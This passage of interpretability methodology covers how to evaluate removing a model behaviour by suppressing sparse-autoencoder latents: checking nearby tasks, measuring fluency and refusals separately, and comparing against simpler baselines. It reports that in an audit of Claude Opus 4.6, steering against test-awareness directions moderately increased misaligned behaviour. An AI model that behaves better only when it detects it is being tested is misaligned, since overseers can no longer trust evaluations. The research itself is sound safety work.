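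The model also has to do other tasks as well as before, including tasks close to the target behaviour. After suppressing the toxic persona latent, for example, one would want to check whether the model can still write a villain's dialogue for a novel. The latent fires on such dialogue, so suppressing it is most likely to cause damage there.

Researchers should measure fluency separately and calculate the rate of the unwanted behaviour only among coherent answers. Wang and colleagues resampled incoherent answers and limited the number that steering could cause. A model may also avoid a behaviour by refusing or leaving the answer blank, so researchers should count those responses separately.

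Finally, removing a behaviour by suppressing latents should be compared with a simple baseline that doesn't use an SAE, such as a prompt, a little fine-tuning on good examples or a direction computed from contrasting prompts. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used only contrast directions. The controls were directions computed from pairs of sentences unrelated to the model's behaviour, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The researchers set the steering strength at about the highest value that kept garbled output negligible, and found no significant change in accuracy on biology tasks. Steering against one of the test-awareness directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits, while the control directions had much smaller effects. The removal can be credited to the dictionary only if suppressing a latent works better than steering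 with a direction like this, when both reduce other abilities equally.
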